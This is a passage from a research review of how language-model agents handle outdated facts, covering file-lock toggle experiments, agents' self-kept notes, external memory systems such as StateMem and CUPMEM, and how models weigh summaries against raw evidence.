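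A narrower test isolates the outdated facts by using 122 pairs of histories that differ only in whether a file starts locked or unlocked, before a single toggle reverses that state. Without reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 of the histories where it was now locked and in only 4 where it was now unlocked. With reasoning, it moved 4 locked files and 37 unlocked ones. When the researchers swapped the reasoning between the two histories in each pair, it moved 39 locked files and 4 unlocked ones, so the model acted on the reasoning even when the history contradicted it.

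Reasoning had a different effect on Qwen3.5-9B. Across 303 pairs, it cut unsafe moves of locked files from 98 to 7, but correct moves of unlocked files barely changed, going from 13 to 12.

### Notes that go out of date

An agent's own notes can also become outdated. Mouseli and Moayedi collected cases in which an agent had correctly noted that a file was unlocked, then announced a toggle that locked it. Without reasoning at the current turn, Qwen3-8B moved the newly locked file in 31 of 75 cases when its notes were in the prompt, compared with 10 when they weren't.

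The note made the model more likely to move the file whether or not there was a toggle. Without notes, the model moved the file 10 times in each case. With notes, it did so 36 times without a toggle and 31 times with one. Because the model barely responded to the toggle with or without notes, these counts are not evidence that the note kept it from noticing the toggle. The added moves were useful while the note was correct and unsafe afterwards. In Qwen3.5-9B, notes didn't increase unsafe moves after a toggle (17 with notes, 20 without).

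When the models reasoned with their notes in the prompt, the toggle did reduce moves, from 52 to 21 in Qwen3-8B and from 40 to 1 in Qwen3.5-9B, which often checked the file first.

In all 21 of Qwen3-8B's remaining errors, the same file had also toggled earlier. In eleven, the model wrote in its reasoning that the file toggled "again" but still concluded that it was unlocked. The researchers therefore labelled each announcement with the command it followed and told the model that every announcement was a separate event. In a rerun, this halved the unsafe moves, from 26 to 13. It had no clear effect on agents that didn't reason.

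### What the model says and what it does

Mouseli and Moayedi also asked the models directly whether each file was locked, and ranked the files by the log-probability margin between "locked" and "unlocked". They then measured how often a locked file ranked above an unlocked one (the AUROC). Qwen3-8B without reasoning scored 0.99 on files whose last stated value was still current and 0.28 on files that had toggled an odd number of times since their value was last stated.

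The model scored 0.28 on the files' current state, whereas a model that had lost track would score about 0.5. After an odd number of toggles, the current state is always the opposite of the last stated one, so the same answers scored against the old values would get 1 − 0.28 = 0.72. The model therefore favoured the old value. Reasoning raised its score on the current state to 0.77. Qwen3.5-9B scored 0.56 on outdated values with or without reasoning, so it was closer to guessing.

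Linear probes on Qwen3-8B also did worse after toggles. Their average AUROC was between 0.87 and 0.94 on current values, depending on the layer, and between 0.54 and 0.61 on outdated ones. In the pairs of toggled histories, a classifier based only on word counts ranked every pair in the wrong order because it relied on the opening value. A probe at layer 8 ranked 11% of the pairs correctly, and one at layer 20 ranked 51% correctly. The deeper hidden states were less tied to the opening text, but no probe did clearly better than chance at any layer. The hidden states may still have encoded the current value, because the probes were trained on ordinary histories, where the last stated value was usually still correct, and may have learned to read that value instead.

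Asking the model about a lock isn't a reliable way to predict its next action. The researchers took toggled pairs in which both the answer and the action followed the outdated value, and used activation patching to trace the source of each. In a middle layer of Qwen3-8B, hidden states from the earlier history accounted for 81% of the difference in the action. The answer depended mostly on the tokens of the question.

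An agent can still try to move locked files when it has a correct list of the locks. Mouseli and Moayedi inserted an accurate table of every file's lock and location into 400 saved prompts, just before the command. The share of Qwen3-8B's attempted moves that targeted locked files fell from 49% to 32%. But the model checked files 18 times instead of 155 and attempted far more moves, so violations rose from 21 to 32. When it used its own reasoning instead of the table, it committed 3. Agents apparently need reasoning both to work out a file's state and to connect that state to what the task allows.

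### Old and new entries in external memory

An agent that works with someone for months can't keep every conversation in its prompt, so many systems save facts as text in an external store and retrieve the ones that seem relevant to a request. They can then retrieve an outdated entry, with or without the current one.

In *STALE*, Chao, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested changes that nobody states outright. In one example, a user says that they cycle to work and, months later, that they have broken a leg. Each of the 400 scenarios has three queries. For this one, the first asks whether the user still cycles to work, another asks for a bike maintenance plan as if they do, and another asks for a commuting plan without mentioning cycling or the injury.

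| System | Asks whether the old fact holds | Assumes the old fact | Depends on the change | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, full history | 80.5% | 22.0% | 63.0% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5.4, full history | 22.0% | 2.0% | 23.0% | 15.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, nearly full history | 19.8% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o mini with LightMem | 37.0% | 0.8% | 15.5% | 17.8% |
| GPT-4o mini with CUPMEM | 90.0% | 76.5% | 37.5% | 68.0% |

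Models often recognised that a fact was outdated when asked, but went along with requests that assumed it was still true. LightMem, an existing memory system, shows how this happens. When new evidence arrived, the system found the related old entry in 60.5% of cases. It marked only 3.3% of those entries for an update, and the rest stayed in memory alongside the new evidence. For requests that assumed the old fact, LightMem retrieved the new evidence 77.5% of the time, but the model still failed in 99% of those cases.

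When CUPMEM, the researchers' own system, saves new information, it marks each affected entry as valid, outdated, replaced or uncertain. It also searches related areas, such as travel habits after an injury. It did much better than the other systems on requests that assumed an old fact was still true, but worse than Gemini on ordinary requests that depended on the change.

Some of the benchmark's answers are debatable. In one scenario, a user who has settled in Portland later finds a bark scorpion in a boot during a spell of dry heat. In the benchmark, this counts as evidence that the user no longer lives in Portland, but the user could be on holiday.

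### When notes have to stay short

Patel (2026), in *Supersede*, studied agents that maintain their own notes. The agent reads several conversations one at a time and rewrites up to 300 characters of notes after each. It then answers a question about a changed fact using only the notes. On 78 questions, GPT-5.4 scored 92% with the full conversations and 77% with its notes.

GPT-4.1 mini's accuracy on 25 questions fell from 68% when the history contained about two conversations to 28% when it contained about 48. Allowing 24 times as much space for notes left accuracy at 28%.

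Many of these errors don't involve an old value. GPT-5.4, for example, answered that it had no information about Rachel when asked where she had moved. The study has no comparable questions about facts that never changed, so it can't separate errors caused by updates from errors that short notes would cause for any fact.

Patel also trained Qwen2.5-3B on invented conversations, rewarding it for giving the current value. Its score on the real questions rose from 7 to 13 out of 78 (9.0% to 16.7%) in a single training run.

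### Marking what an update affects

In *Can Agent Memory Systems Track Evolving State?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that sorts errors by type. Its 234 conversations cover research projects, shopping and personal finance. Some questions concern amounts that depend on a changed fact, such as a budget that depends on a price. For each question, they worked out in advance which wrong answer a careless reader would give.

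The memory system StateMem breaks each message into separate facts and records which ones depend on which. When a new fact replaces an old one, it hides the old fact from the model and flags everything that depends on that fact for rechecking. With StateMem, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 36.3% of the questions correctly, compared with 20.5% with the best alternative and 14.9% when it read the full conversation. With Qwen3.5-9B, StateMem scored 23.3%, barely ahead of another system's 22.4%.

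Marking replaced facts helped most, raising DeepSeek's accuracy from 17.4% to 29.8%. The complete system scored slightly higher without the dependency flags, at 37.3%, partly because the flags sometimes led the model to abandon answers that were still right.

Even with StateMem, DeepSeek gave the expected wrong answer to 49.1% of the questions. Some of those answers are prominent values from the conversation rather than outdated ones. Fan and colleagues also caution that they designed StateMem to counter the kinds of mistake the benchmark tests, so its lead may be smaller elsewhere.

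A simpler method worked better when the whole conversation fitted in the prompt. The model first listed every change to the relevant values in order, then recalculated anything that depended on them. On 60 questions, this raised accuracy to between 57% and 75%, depending on the model and memory system. When the model instead began by writing an ordinary summary of the same length, accuracy was between 25% and 57%.

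Just turning on DeepSeek's reasoning didn't help in a separate test, where it got 42 of 50 questions right without reasoning and 38 with it. A difference in tasks may explain why this result seems to conflict with the file-system experiment. The questions here required only information from past conversations, whereas the file-system agent had to work out a lock's state and also decide whether the task allowed a move.

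### Summaries and the evidence behind them

Many memory systems save space by replacing a record with a summary. The two may support the same answer now but respond differently to new evidence, as Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Future*, showed with coin tosses. Models read either a list of 64 outcomes or just the totals. An ideal observer who starts with no preference and sees k heads in n tosses predicts heads with probability

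p = (k + 1) / (n + 2)

The order of the outcomes doesn't matter, so the list and the totals should have the same effect. After 16 more tosses, the new outcomes should determine about 16 / (64 + 16) = 20% of the estimate.

The researchers selected cases in which a model gave almost the same estimate from the list as from the totals, then added the same 16 tosses to both. In five of six models, one estimate moved 1.6 to 2.5 times as far as the other. The estimate from the totals moved further in four of these models, and the estimate from the list moved further in the fifth.

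They also calculated how many new tosses would carry as much weight as each belief. In Qwen3.8-27B, the 64 earlier tosses counted as much as 38 new ones when given as a list and 151 when given as totals. Sixteen new tosses would determine about 30% of the estimate after the list and 10% after the totals. Larger models weren't consistently closer to 64. When three of the models wrote out the counts and added them up before answering, the 64 tosses counted as much as 58 to 67 new ones in either form. Among recent proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, but GPT-6 Sol gave the totals 55% to 73% of the list's weight.

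An agent that gives a summary too much weight may hold on to an outdated belief for too long, while one that gives it too little may let a few exceptions overturn a belief that is still right. The experiment didn't use a coin whose bias changes or a real memory system, so the size of this effect in agents is unknown. Li and colleagues recommend that summaries preserve the amount of evidence, but stating that amount helps only if the model calculates with it.

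### What each remedy fixes and costs

Reasoning before each action lets an agent work out a value that nobody has written down, but it takes time. Qwen3-8B wrote about 8,300 characters per turn in the file-system task, or 3,600 when its earlier reasoning stayed in the prompt. Reasoning also doesn't guarantee the right result, since even frontier models made mistakes on the long operational logs of Guo and colleagues. Labelling the order of events adds only a few words per event and addresses one mistake, confusing a new change with an earlier one. But the software needs a record of the order, and the model still has to reason about it.

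An explicit state record is most useful when the history no longer fits in the prompt. *Agent-BRACE* (Singh, Khan and colleagues, 2026) trained one model to maintain a list of statements about the world, each with a label from "confirmed" to "unknown". A second model used the list, the goal and the latest observation to choose actions. In text adventures, a pair of Qwen3-4B models completed 79.3% of tasks, compared with 74.0% for a single model trained to act on the full history. The prompt stayed about the same size throughout, but the method requires training and running two models, and it did worse than the single model on cooking tasks. StateMem needs no training but calls a model for every message, or roughly 165 to 600 times per conversation. The controller that Dokme and Heck added to booking conversations only corrects queries before they reach the database.

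Removing old entries prevents the model from copying them. *MoM* (2026) describes a system that does this when a question arrives. It retrieves 12 messages and looks for pairs with similar content but different dates. For each such pair, a model judges whether the two messages give different values for the same thing, and if they do, the system drops the earlier message. Twelve messages form 66 pairs, so a single question could require up to 66 judgments.

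Leaving old entries in view can also cause errors. In *Ground Truth First* (2026), a model answered 79 of 81 questions correctly when memory described a fact's history in prose, but 72 when memory listed dated versions of the fact, including superseded ones. Varshney and Yadav's models likewise followed more withdrawn rules when the prompt listed those rules under a warning.

Removing outdated facts can hide a fact that is still current if the system makes a mistaken match. Like cache eviction, it can also make questions about the past harder to answer. StateMem reduces this second risk by keeping replaced facts in storage, where a separate search could still find them.
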